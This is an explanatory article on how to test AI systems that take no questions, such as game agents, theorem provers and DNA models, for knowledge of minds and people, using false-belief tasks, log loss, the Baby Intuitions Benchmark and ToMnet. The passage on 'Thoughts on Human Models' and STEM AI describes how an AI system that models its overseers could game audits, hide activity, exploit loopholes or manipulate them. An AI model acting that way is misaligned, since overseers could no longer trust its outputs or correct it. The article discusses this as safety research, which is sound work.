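# Testing what a model that cannot read questions knows about people

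## Why test such models for knowledge of people, and what counts as knowledge

An AI system's social knowledge is whatever it has learned about minds in general, how people in particular behave, or human society. A tester can look for this knowledge in a chatbot by asking it questions, but many AI systems can't read questions. They take in board positions, logical formulas, DNA letters or air pressures, and return moves, proofs, more DNA letters or tomorrow's air pressures. To find out what such a system has learned about people, a tester has to use those same inputs and outputs. Most of the methods for doing this come from research on animals, infants, game programs and data compression that was done for other purposes.

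### What goes in and what comes out

Game-playing agents are the easiest to picture. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, takes in a position and puts out a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of who will win. It learned by self-play, meaning only from games against copies of itself, so no human game entered its training. (The rules of chess are a human invention, of course, and those did enter.)

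A symbolic theorem prover takes in axioms and a conjecture in formal logic, then uses rules its programmers wrote to search for a derivation of the conjecture. A neural theorem prover has learned which steps tend to work. It takes in the state of an unfinished proof and outputs a next step. A proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics, then accepts or rejects that step.

Scientific models work on sequences and measurements. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes Evo 2, a model that reads DNA one nucleotide (A, C, G or T) at a time and gives a probability for each possible next nucleotide. The larger version was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides. A molecular model may take in a chain of amino acids and predict the shape it folds into. A weather model takes in temperature, wind and pressure on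 a grid over the globe and predicts their values on the same grid some hours later.

None of these systems can read a question, but some may still have learned from text, a distinction people easily miss. AlphaProof, an olympiad-level prover from Google DeepMind (2024), works in Lean, yet it combines AlphaZero's learning method with a pre-trained language model. On the leaderboard that *Numina Fuse* (2026) cites for PutnamBench, a set of 672 competition problems in Lean, several provers are listed as solving every problem, and one of those entries includes the name of the language model DeepSeek V4. Such a prover may accept only Lean and still retain much of what its language model learned from human writing. Outsiders can tell from a model's inputs and outputs whether it has a language interface, but they often cannot see the history that would show whether it learned from text. *The time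 window before biological AI spreads*, an article on the governance of biological models, warns that closed datasets leave outsiders unsure what a model can do.

### The case for keeping people out

The fullest argument for caring whether a chess program or a DNA model knows about people comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thinking of systems far more capable than those of the time, they urged safety researchers to put more effort into designs that do without "human models", by which they meant learned models of what people approve of, prefer or do.

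Their first reason is that a system's knowledge of people can make audits less reliable. Suppose a powerful system designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its makers run it on made-up city data, and the plans look sensible. The judges want good plans but can observe only whether a plan looks good. A system that knows nothing about its judges cannot aim for plans that look good to them but aren't. If it knows what impresses them, it can, and passing inspection becomes weaker evidence that a plan is good. For illustration, suppose half the plans a system produces are good, and every good plan looks good. If one bad plan in ten also looks good, then a plan that passes inspection is good with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), about 91%. If the system has learned what impresses the judges, so that eight bad plans in ten look good, the probability falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), about 56%.

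Kumar and Garrabrant put this in terms of mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The more mutual information a system's outputs have with the judgement used to audit them, the less independent the audit is. They compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose score goes up but becomes a worse measure of whether the student knows the material. They grant that leaving people out does not remove the problem. If the makers reject odd-looking designs and rework the system until the designs look right, their debugging favours versions that fool them. They consider this pressure weaker because it acts between versions of the system, not inside the system's own search.

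The other main reason is manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers can much more easily hide activity from them, find loopholes they will miss or persuade them, and the essay places human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space". Bugs add to the danger, on this view, because a system that pursues the wrong goal by mistake does more harm if the goal concerns human preferences with a plus sign flipped to a minus than if it concerns abstract puzzles. The essay adds two more speculative worries, that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that modelling goal-directed creatures might produce goal-directed parts inside the system. These are all arguments, with no experiments behind them. The point about audits seems the strongest because it requires no assumption about the system's goals, only that its search rewards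 approval and that it has learned what earns approval.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure it was not reasoning about anything outside that sandbox. Hubinger also lists two drawbacks. A model that never reasons about people cannot help align other AI systems with them, and a model that stays inside its sandbox might still build another model that does not. Later proposals rely on ignorance more loosely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows that people might operate narrow agents safely if limits on the agents' capabilities make the risk of losing control small enough, and *The 2026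 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists limiting autonomy, generality or intelligence as one way to avoid hazardous capabilities.

A plan that relies on a model's ignorance of people needs a way to check that ignorance. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that choosing training data carefully is not enough. A transit problem is about moving people around, so stating it describes them a little. Even abstract puzzles, they write, contain information about whoever designed them, and scientific data can carry human traces too. They expect a system that learns in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to form human models than one that learns from human text and video, but it could still form them.

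The main reply, as Rohin Shah of DeepMind summarised it after a discussion with Garrabrant in February 2021, is that a ban on human models also gives up useful human oversight. People can reward a system for results alone, and the results of a physics calculation contain little information about people. But they may also want to grade how the system reasons, in the hope of catching bad reasoning early. Those grades contain a lot of information about the graders, which the system will pick up as it learns to satisfy them. Shah thought oversight was the better option, but agreed that developers should favour using AI for physics and engineering over sales and marketing. In an earlier written reply, Shah had argued that a system needs information about people to be useful, and that the more precisely its behaviour fits what they want, the more information about their wants it must contain.

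Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about how far to trust oversight. Garrabrant could imagine overseers learning, after a couple of decades of effort, to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but saw no hope of their telling honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning about people. Garrabrant therefore drew the line at any reasoning about people. Shah was more hopeful. A tester need not take a side, but Garrabrant's position is the one that depends on being able to detect when a system is reasoning about people.

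Shah thought human modelling should be described as a matter of degree and that a yes-or-no answer would mislead, so a good test should measure how much of it a model does. Shah also worried that much more capable STEM systems might seek resources, find that getting them required learning about the outside world, and then learn about people very quickly. A test that finds no knowledge of people therefore describes the model only at the time of the test.

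### Minds, people and society

"Knowledge of people" covers at least three things that can come apart, and a test for one of them may miss the others entirely.

Mental-state attribution, also called theory of mind, means predicting what an agent will do from what it wants, sees or believes, and the agent need not be human. For example, to bet well, a program that learns poker by self-play has to allow for the cards an opponent probably holds, given how that opponent has bet, and for what its own bets reveal. It could become very good at this without learning any facts about human beings. Its training would not teach it that people get tired, or bluff more when they are losing, because its opponents never did.

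A table could record how often people name each number when asked for one from one to ten. People favour seven, so the table would predict the next person's answer better than chance. It would therefore hold a regularity specific to humans. But it would not represent wants or beliefs, and it would not help answer even the simplest question about what somebody can see.

A model that forecasts electricity demand from past demand alone can learn something about society. It will learn that demand dips on two days out of every seven. The seven-day week is a social convention that matches no astronomical cycle, so the model has in effect learned about the weekend. It has learned nothing about what anyone thinks or feels, or about how any one person behaves. The line between people and society is blurry here, since a weekend is also something people do. Still, a tester who gave this model a puzzle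 about beliefs would wrongly conclude that it knew nothing of human affairs.

These distinctions also matter for the safety argument. An audience member asked Garrabrant and Shah which side of the barrier reasoning about agents in general should fall on, since a system might attack whoever runs its sandbox without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant found such reasoning worrying, though less so than knowledge of people, and Shah would have put it outside the barrier along with the rest. The poker program is therefore a more interesting case for the safety argument than the table of favourite numbers, even though only the table is about humans.

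Mutual information with people is too weak a standard for knowledge of them, as another participant in the discussion pointed out. A model of falling bodies correctly predicts that a person who steps off a ladder goes down, but that isn't social knowledge. The participant suggested counting only the mutual information that remains once physics and other background facts are given. In practice, testers can compare the model with a human-free baseline, a predictor that is competent in the domain but has learned from nothing that people made. Whatever the model predicts about people better than the baseline does is a candidate for social knowledge.

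### A marble and a unit of surprise

The best-known test of mental-state attribution comes from developmental psychology. A child is told a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child must say where Sally will look first when she comes back for her marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. Most four- and five-year-olds get this right, but most three-year-olds point to the box, where the marble is. Psychologists call this a false-belief task because it tests whether the child expects Sally to act on a belief that the child knows is wrong.

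The story is informative because Sally's belief about where the marble is differs from where it actually is. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child who thinks about Sally's beliefs and a child who thinks only about marbles would both say "basket", so the answer wouldn't distinguish them. Even when Anne moves the marble, a child can say "basket" without thinking about beliefs, by following the rule "people go back to where they put things". One way to test for this is to let Sally watch the move through a window, so that she believes the marble is in the box while the rule still predicts "basket". A discriminating item is a case like this, where the hypothesis of interest and a simpler rival predict different answers.

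A child answers by pointing. Many of the models above put out probabilities, which hold more information than a point, and log loss is the standard way to score them. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. In base 2 the unit is the bit:

loss = −log₂(p)

If a model gave probability 1/8 to the event that occurred, its loss, also called surprise, is 3 bits, because 1/8 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2. The loss is zero if the model gave the event probability 1, and infinite if it gave it probability 0. Suppose a model gives probability 7/8 to Sally going to the basket and 1/8 to her going to the box. Its loss is about 0.19 bits if she goes to the basket and 3 bits if she goes to the box. A model that gives each place probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit either way.

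Over many cases, a model gets the lowest log loss by giving the true probabilities. Suppose agents in Sally's position go to the basket 75% of the time. A model that predicts this with 75% probability has an average loss of 0.81 bits. A model that predicts it with 99% probability averages about 1.67 bits, because its loss is so large when the agent goes elsewhere. The two models would tie if they were scored only on their top choice.

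*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) studies language models in a game with two possible moves, where all forecasts of the opponent on the same side of 50% lead to the same best reply. A player can therefore improve its results while its forecasts stay poor. In one test, GPT-5.4 chose the reference best action 66.7% of the time, and 96.3% when the experimenters gave it beliefs about the opponent from a simulator. The beliefs it reported on its own were less accurate than a constant guess, so it was far better at using knowledge of an opponent than at acquiring it. These models could report their beliefs when asked. If an agent only outputs moves, the tester has little evidence besides how well it plays, and that alone doesn't show what the agent has learned about its opponent.

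Log loss can also reveal a gap in what a model has learned. Brixi and colleagues
left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, out of Evo 2's training data. To check that the omission had worked, they measured the model's perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits. (Blind guessing among the four DNA letters gives a loss of 2 bits per letter, or a perplexity of 4.) They found high perplexity on the genomes of those viruses. They also found no correlation between the probabilities that Evo 2 gave to proteins from viruses that infect humans and how well those proteins function. Both results, obtained without asking the model anything in words, indicated that the knowledge was missing or weak.

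It was a favourable case, though, because the missing knowledge consisted of DNA sequences and the test material therefore already existed in the model's alphabet. No known stretch of DNA describes Sally's mistake about the marble, so a tester must first create the material for questions about minds.

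## Turning a question into a situation and a measurable response

Psychologists can't ask a chimpanzee or a one-year-old what another person thinks, so they have spent decades building situations in which a subject that knows something about minds behaves differently from one that doesn't. A tester can use the same method on an AI system that can't read questions.

The tester starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. "The model understands people" is too vague to rule out any result, so the tester might instead claim that the model predicts an agent will search where it last saw the object. They then build a situation in which the prediction depends on whether the claim is true, and pick a response that the subject can give and the tester can measure. Next, they list every simpler rule that would produce the same response. The first version of the situation usually fails to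 rule out at least one of these, so the tester has to change it.

### Apes, infants and hidden objects

To test whether chimpanzees know what other chimpanzees can see, Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and their colleagues had pairs of them compete for food, in experiments published in 2000 and 2001. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee faced each other across a room that held two pieces of food, one in the open and one behind a small barrier where only the subordinate could see it. Dominants take the food they see, so a subordinate that keeps track of its rival's view should head for the piece behind the barrier. The subordinates tended to do so.

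A simpler explanation for the same choice is that a nervous animal may just like to eat next to a barrier. But the preference went away when the barrier was transparent and hid nothing. In later versions, the dominant either watched the experimenters hide the food or did not. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* summarizes these experiments as showing that apes tend to go for food that a dominant can't see, or has not just seen someone hide.

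False beliefs proved harder. In a series of studies cited in the same paper, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans gave no reliable sign of understanding them. Then Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) changed the response being measured. They used an anticipatory-looking test that psychologists had developed for infants, which records where the subject looks just before an actor does something (Bugnyar, 2017, *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*). The apes watched films. In the version described in *When shapes are more than shapes*, an ape-like character hides an object under one of two boxes while a man looks on, then moves it to the other box once the man has gone. The object leaves the scene before the man returns, so an ape could not do well just by looking at the object. In the first experiment, 30 apes looked at one of the two places, and 20 of them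 looked first at the one where the man would wrongly expect to find what he was looking for. In the second, 17 of 22 did. Chance alone would produce results at least this good about 5% of the time in the first experiment and just under 1% of the time in the second, so the second is stronger evidence.

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) measured infants' surprise by how long they looked at a scene. Their 56 subjects, all about 15 months old, watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, sometimes in her sight and sometimes not, and she reached into one of the boxes. This is called a violation-of-expectation test, and it relies on infants' tendency to look longer at scenes that contradict their expectations. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* explains that looking times can reveal an expectation that a child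 cannot put into words. The infants looked longer when the woman's reach did not fit what she had seen. If the measure is sound, children pass a false-belief test more than two years before most of them pass the spoken one.

Looking-based measures may not be sound. In a preregistered study published in 2018, Louisa Kulke and colleagues tried to repeat four influential anticipatory-looking tasks with the original materials. Only one reliably gave the original result, and it no longer did once they removed confounds from the design. Attempts to repeat the violation-of-expectation findings have also had mixed results, and *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers still disagree about whether such measures are valid. Small samples and fidgeting babies explain part of the problem, and neither affects tests of AI systems. But the confounds would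 remain in those tests, and running more trials would only reproduce their effects more precisely.

### The objection from behaviour rules

The transparent barrier ruled out one simpler explanation. Daniel Povinelli, a comparative psychologist, and Jennifer Vonk have argued that experiments like these can never rule out all of them. The subject always uses something it can observe, such as a rival facing the food, to predict something else it can observe, such as the rival going for the food. It could make that prediction from an idea of what the rival sees, or from a learned rule that animals go for food they have faced. Its behavior would be the same either way, and any cue that could prompt the idea could also trigger the rule.

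Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, make a similar point with an imaginary robot. In the mirror test for self-recognition, an experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's forehead and watches whether the animal touches its forehead when it sees its reflection. An engineer could write one line of code that raises a robot's arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in view. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself or that people pass the same way. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a model gives the answers people give from whether it computes them as people do.

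One reply to Povinelli is that representing an internal state reduces the number of links a subject needs. Suppose four different signs indicate that somebody knows where the food is, and that knowing it affects five kinds of behaviour. A subject that ties every sign directly to every behaviour needs 4 × 5 = 20 rules. A subject that ties the signs to one internal state, and the state to the behaviours, needs 4 + 5 = 9 links. Andrew Whiten, who studies primate behaviour, used this kind of reasoning to say when reading behaviour becomes reading minds. It also suggests a test, though the version for AI models is proposed here and is not a published result. The test would teach the model a fifth sign using only one of the behaviours, then check whether its predictions for the other four change too. If the model used separate rules for each pairing, there would be no reason for those predictions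 to change.

Another reply is that chimpanzees respond flexibly. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes chimpanzees that were getting food from a man on a stool, with a second food bucket some metres away. When the man stood up and turned towards the bucket, the chimpanzees rushed there ahead of him. If a walkie-talkie had just called from that direction, they stayed put longer, although the man's movement was exactly the same. This rules out the simple rule "standing up means food over there", but not a longer rule that includes the walkie-talkie, and Povinelli's argument allows rules of any length.

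The best reply comes from a blindfold experiment of a kind that Povinelli and Vonk themselves had called for. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) lists it in a survey of infant research. Atsushi Senju and colleagues (2011) let 18-month-olds try on either an opaque blindfold or a trick one that they could see through. The infants then watched an actor in a blindfold while an object changed places. Only those who had worn the opaque blindfold anticipated the actor's actions as if the actor had a false belief. Both groups watched the same behaviour, so a rule learned from watching other people can't explain the difference. The infants had to draw on their own experience of seeing or not seeing. Kano and colleagues found the same pattern in apes in 2019, using a barrier instead of a blindfold.

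The survey also lists a study by Jessica Yott and Diane Poulin-Dubois (2012) that tested the rule directly. They first accustomed 18-month-olds to a person who saw a toy go into one box and then looked in the other. In the false-belief test that followed, the infants still looked longer when the searcher went to the box that held the toy. The infants had not simply adopted the pattern they had just seen, though an older habit of expecting people to return to where they left things could have outweighed it.

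Povinelli is right, I think most testers would have to grant, that no finite set of behaviour tests excludes every conceivable rule.

That limits what a test can establish, so testers should report which rules their results exclude. The limit matters less for the safety argument, since a good rule about faces could help a system evade its overseers just as an idea of seeing could.

### Choosing the response

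The feeding experiments measured an action, the ape films measured a first glance, and the infant study measured a length of time. AI systems have rough equivalents of all three, and they can also give some responses that no animal can.

An action is the easiest response to record, though it holds less information than a probability. Surprise suits models that only predict. The tester shows the model two endings to the same story and compares the losses. If the model gave the expected ending probability 0.6 and the unexpected one 0.15, the unexpected ending is log₂(0.6/0.15) = 2 bits more surprising. If a network doesn't output probabilities, the tester can measure surprise by prediction error instead. In *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark of reasoning about simple agents, one network's surprise is the distance between the path it predicted for an agent and the path the agent took.

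Game programs also produce a value estimate, a forecast of how well they will do. Suppose a hypothetical card-game program receives a record of which cards each player has seen. The tester gives it two positions that differ only in whether the opponent has seen a certain card. If the value estimate changes, the program is using what the opponent knows, unless the estimate changes whenever any player sees any card. The tester can check for that by repeating the test with a worthless card. Search effort, the number of positions or proof steps a program examines before it settles, is the closest equivalent to an infant's looking time. It is also the hardest response to interpret, because a program may search longer just because the position is complicated.

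A model's total surprise over a sequence can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, studied video models that predict features of coming frames, using pairs of clips in which one shows a physically impossible event. They scored each pair twice, first over the whole predicted clip and then only at the place and time of the violation. For one model, the two scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). In 19 of those, the whole-clip score was correct and the local score was not, so the apparent success came from parts of the clip outside the violation. The same mistake can occur with a model of moves or nucleotides. If one sequence is less surprising by 2 bits at the symbol where the agent chooses, but more surprising by 3 bits over the forty symbols around it, the total gives the wrong answer. The tester should keep those other symbols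 identical and score only the choice.

A model may also react to anything unusual. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) controls for this by comparing a model's surprise when an object teleports, which no action could cause, with its surprise when something changes colour. In a simple two-room world, surprise at the teleport was 7.5 times surprise at the recolouring for one model and 1.3 times for another. Surprise was higher at the teleport for both models, so both would have passed a test that left out the recolouring.

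### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned a set of infant experiments into a test for neural networks. The material consists of silent animations of coloured shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarization trials, in which an agent behaves consistently, followed by a test trial that ends in either an expected or an unexpected way. The network predicts the agent's next move or the next frame, and its largest error during the test trial counts as its surprise. It scores a point when the unexpected ending gives the larger error, so guessing earns 50%. (Gandhi and colleagues used the largest error because alternatives such as the average gave consistently lower scores, which is a slightly generous way to choose a measure.)

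In the preference task, the agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, with that object in roughly the same place each time. Then the objects swap places. In the expected ending, the agent follows its object to the new place. In the unexpected ending, it takes its old route and arrives at the other object. The unexpected ending looks more like what the network has just seen, so a network that relies on resemblance will choose wrongly. The 28,000 training episodes contain only expected endings and simpler tasks, so the network can't learn the answers from examples.

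Researchers have run the test on three kinds of neural network and one Bayesian model. Gandhi and colleagues supplied the first networks, including BC-MLP, which predicts moves, and Video-RNN, which predicts frames. *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) introduced IRENE, which receives each scene as a graph of objects and their spatial relations. In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) trained a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to predict frames. The Bayesian model, HBToM, comes from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022). It has goals, preferences and efficient movement built in, and it infers from the familiarization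 trials which goals an agent has and how efficiently the agent moves. The scores are percentages of pairs.

| Task | BC-MLP | Video-RNN | IRENE | Transformer | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for an object | 26.3 | 47.6 | 48.5 | 73.7 | 99.7 |
| Preferences belong to one agent | 48.7 | 50.3 | 74.9 | 50.2 | 99.2 |
| Agent that moved inefficiently before | 73.8 | 50.1 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 96.6 |
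| Key needed to remove a barrier | 47.1 | 62.9 | 83.5 | 21.4 | 99.7 |

Scores far below 50% are informative, because a network has to follow some rule to be wrong that often. BC-MLP scored 26.3% because it tied the agent's preference to a place. Video-RNN scored near 50% but wasn't guessing, since in about 70% of trials it predicted that the agent would go to the closer object. The Transformer scored 21.4% on a test involving a barrier around the agent. In training, the barrier faded after the agent had fetched a key and put it in a lock. The network seems to have learned that barriers fade after a certain number of frames, but in the test the agent has farther to travel. IRENE did well at tying preferences to a particular agent but scored no better than chance on whether agents prefer objects at all, so something other than preference may explain its 74.9%.

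HBToM's near-perfect scores show that a system that reasons about goals can solve the tasks, but not that a network could learn to do so from watching. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tuned HBToM's final judgement on a synthetic validation set, which is partly why Bortoletto and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

Despite the benchmark's name, a high score means agreement with what its designers took to be correct, which only partly matches what babies expect. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the animations to 11-month-olds, with 47 to 49 infants on each task in the main experiment. The infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in two of the six tasks, the one about preferred objects and the one about an efficient agent taking a detour, and showed no reliable difference on the other four. The researchers then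 measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' pattern across all six tasks. The closest network was off by 0.297 on a standardised scale, while a dummy model that showed no surprise at anything was off by only 0.143.

### Eight versions of Sally's problem

None of the original tasks involves a false belief, but Li and colleagues added a pair that does. An agent looks for an object in one of two rooms, and a second agent moves the object to the other room, either while the first agent is watching or while it is away. Their Transformer scored 97.5% when the first agent saw the move and 2.4% when it did not.

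Let *a* be the marble's first location, *b* its final location, and *s* = 1 if Sally saw what happened in between and 0 if she did not. A subject that tracks her belief answers *b* when *s* = 1 and *a* when *s* = 0. With two possible locations, *a*, *b* and *s* can be combined in eight ways.

| First location *a* | Final location *b* | Sally saw (*s*) | Belief answer | "Always *b*" | "Always *a*" |
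|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 1 | left | right answer | right answer |
| left | left | 0 | left | right answer | right answer |
| right | right | 1 | right | right answer | right answer |
| right | right | 0 | right | right answer | right answer |
| left | right | 1 | right | right answer | wrong |
| right | left | 1 | left | right answer | wrong |
| left | right | 0 | left | wrong | right answer |
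| right | left | 0 | right | wrong | right answer |

A subject that always answers *b* ignores Sally and reports where the marble is. It gets six of the eight cases right. A subject that always answers *a* ignores everything after the first scene and also gets six right. Scoring all eight cases together would therefore give 75% to two subjects that know nothing about beliefs. Belief and reality differ only in the last two rows. A subject could pass both by always answering *a*, and only the two rows above them would reveal that it was doing so.

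Average log loss hides the problem just as well. A model that always gives *b* a probability of 0.75 has an average loss of 0.81 bits, which is better than the 1 bit for an even guess, but its loss is 2 bits on each of the two rows that matter.

The score should therefore exclude the four cases in which the marble stays put, because they don't distinguish between the rules, though they remain useful for checking that the model follows the story at all. The other four form two matched pairs, each with the same *a* and *b* but a different *s*, and the model should earn a point only if it gets both members of a pair right. Each fixed rule then scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%. If the model outputs probabilities, the tester can subtract its log-probability for *b* when *s* = 0 from its log-probability for *b* when *s* = 1, which cancels out any general bias towards *b* or the left-hand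 side.

Li and colleagues' Transformer follows the "always *b*" pattern almost perfectly, so it isn't guessing, even though its two scores average 49.95%. If its test items had formed matched pairs, it could have got both members right in at most 2.4% of them. Li and colleagues point out that the failure need not be about beliefs, because the network may never have learned that a screen blocks an agent's view.

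Experimenters who test children with the Sally-Anne story also ask where the marble is now and where it was at first. Mao and colleagues explain that these control questions check that a correct answer about Sally rests on following the story. A model that takes no questions needs substitutes for them. The tester can have an agent who saw everything fetch the marble, which shows whether the model has kept track of its real location. The tester can also place a screen between an agent and an object that never moves, which shows whether the model knows that screens block an agent's view. Researchers have already adapted the Sally-Anne story to gridworlds, where such control items are easy to build.

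Other items test whether the model is following a simpler rule about who left instead of tracking Sally's belief. If Sally leaves but returns before the move, a model that tracks her belief should answer *b*, while the rule "answer *a* if Sally ever left" gives *a*. If a bystander leaves and Sally stays, the belief-based answer is still *b*, but the rule "answer *a* if anyone left" gives *a*. A version in which Anne recolours the marble without moving it shows how much of the model's reaction is to change in general.

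The encoding can also contain the answer. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) converts Sally-Anne stories from text into graphs, which a system without language could in principle take in. The graph records which container each character believes the object is in. To test whether a model works out beliefs for itself, a tester would have to delete that record and leave only the information about who was present when the object moved.

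A model could pass every item so far with one rule, "Sally goes where she last saw the marble". This is the behaviour rule in Povinelli's objection, and the blindfold experiment suggests how to test for it in a model that acts in a simulated world. The tester could build red and blue screens that look equally solid from the front, then let the model stand behind them and learn that it can see through only the red ones. Sally then stands behind a red or a blue screen while the marble moves. A model that carries over its own experience should predict *b* for red and *a* for blue, even if it has never watched another agent behind either. This test is also a construction, and it can't be used on a model that only reads recorded sequences, because such a model has no view of its own to learn from.

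## Belief, goal and partner tests for game-playing agents

Networks that predict what other agents will do are easier to test for mental-state attribution than networks that play the game themselves, because a tester can compare the predictions with what the agents go on to do. A network that plays outputs only its own moves, so the tester has to use a game in which the best move depends on what somebody else has seen, or pair the network with a partner and measure how well the two do together.

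### Watching other agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, the best-known watcher network. Later gridworld tests still use parts of its design.

ToMnet has three parts. The first reads recordings of an agent's past episodes and condenses them into a short list of numbers that represents the agent's character. The second reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The third combines both with the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next move, the object it will eventually take and the squares it will visit. The network is not told what an agent wants or which agent it is observing.

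A simple early experiment shows what this kind of training teaches. Its agents moved at random, but each had its own fixed probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a distribution with a setting α. When α is small, nearly every agent has one favourite action, and when α is large, agents mix their actions. If an observer has seen an agent take some action n times in N moves, the best estimate that it will do so next time is

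probability = (n + α) / (N + 5α)

Before any observations, the probability of each action is 1/5, whatever α is. After seeing one step to the left, an observer used to agents with favourite actions (α = 0.01) should expect another with probability 1.01/1.05, or 96%. An observer used to agents that mix their actions (α = 3) should expect it with probability 4/16, or 25%. ToMnet came close to the ideal estimates for whichever population it trained on, so it had learned how much to infer from a single move by that kind of agent.

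The agents in the false-belief experiment were neural networks too. They had learned to move around an 11×11 grid of walls and coloured objects by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for reward. Each agent saw only a 5×5 window centred on itself but could remember what it had seen earlier. To earn the most reward, it had to reach a subgoal, marked by a star, and then take its favourite object. When it stepped on the star, the four objects had a 0.1 probability of instantly trading places. The agent could react to a swap inside its window, but if the swap happened outside, it acted on an outdated memory, as Sally does.

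ToMnet saw the whole grid, including every swap. It trained on 40 of these agents, and Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested it on 40 new ones, showing it four past episodes of each. For the main test they built a gridworld version of the Sally-Anne story. An agent sees its favourite blue object, walks away to the star, and would normally turn back for the object. By making the walk longer or shorter, they put the object outside or inside the agent's window when the swap occurred. They then measured how much the swap reduced the probability of turning back:

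reduction = (probability without swap − probability with swap) / probability without swap

For example, a fall in probability from 0.8 to 0.2 would be a 75% reduction. The real agents became far less likely to turn back when the swap was within two squares, where they could see it, and did not change course when it was farther away. ToMnet predicted the same pattern, although its input showed the swap in both cases.

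Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested swaps in ordinary mazes that they had not arranged by hand. They measured how much each swap changed an agent's action probabilities. For the real agents, the effect on the next move stopped at the edge of the window. ToMnet had learned only a soft limit of visibility. Its predicted effect shrank with distance but continued past the edge, so it gave some probability to reactions that the agent could not have had.

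A network could produce the same downward slope by learning a simpler rule, that distant changes matter less to an agent's next step, because the window is a square around the agent and an unseen swap is always a distant one. A version with a mixed population gives better evidence. Some agents saw a 3×3 window and others up to 9×9, so a swap three squares away was visible to a 9×9 agent but not to a 3×3 agent. ToMnet had to infer from past behaviour how far each agent could see, and it predicted different reactions accordingly. A rule about distance alone can't produce that difference but, as in Povinelli's objection, a longer rule about how far away this particular agent's reactions usually extend still could.

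Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised that the pattern stayed qualitatively the same when ToMnet's training contained no swaps, so ToMnet can't have memorised how agents respond to them. It presumably learned enough from ordinary episodes, where agents often walk past a favourite object just outside their window.

In a further version, the agents also reported where they believed each object to be, and ToMnet learned to predict those reports from behaviour alone. It needed the reports during training, and Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that real agents rarely supply them. The cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger also criticises ToMnet for needing 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. Mao and colleagues report that a baby learning the same way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. This is a problem for ToMnet as a theory of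 how children learn, but not for the test, which measures only what a network knows after training.

### Beliefs that a tester can edit

A recent successor can be tested more directly. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places in six categories. Every place is open, but some pedestrians believe certain places are closed and go elsewhere. The network receives a pedestrian's earlier walks and the beginning of the current one. A pedestrian who used to visit a place often but recently stopped may believe it has closed.

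The network first estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from earlier walks, then predicts the destination from those estimates and the current path. The final prediction uses no other information about the earlier walks, so a tester can overwrite a belief and see what changes. When Doering and colleagues marked a place as closed in the estimated beliefs, the predicted probability of going there fell, though they describe the effect as complex. When they changed the estimated preference to a different kind of activity, the predictions moved towards places that offered it.

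This is better evidence about beliefs than a correct forecast, because it shows that the belief estimate affects the prediction. But the simulator supplied the true beliefs and preferences during training, so the network did not discover them. Doering and colleagues say that without such labels, nobody could distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has learned some behavioural correlate of them. Most models that a tester meets will also have no labelled belief estimate to overwrite.

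### Beliefs about beliefs

In a harder form of the false-belief task, the subject must work out what one character thinks another character thinks. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* reports that a network called ToMNN, trained only on what single characters believe, could answer such questions well above chance. ToMNN reads stories in words, so it isn't an example of a model without language, but the paper's evidence is still worth examining because the same mistake could occur in any format.

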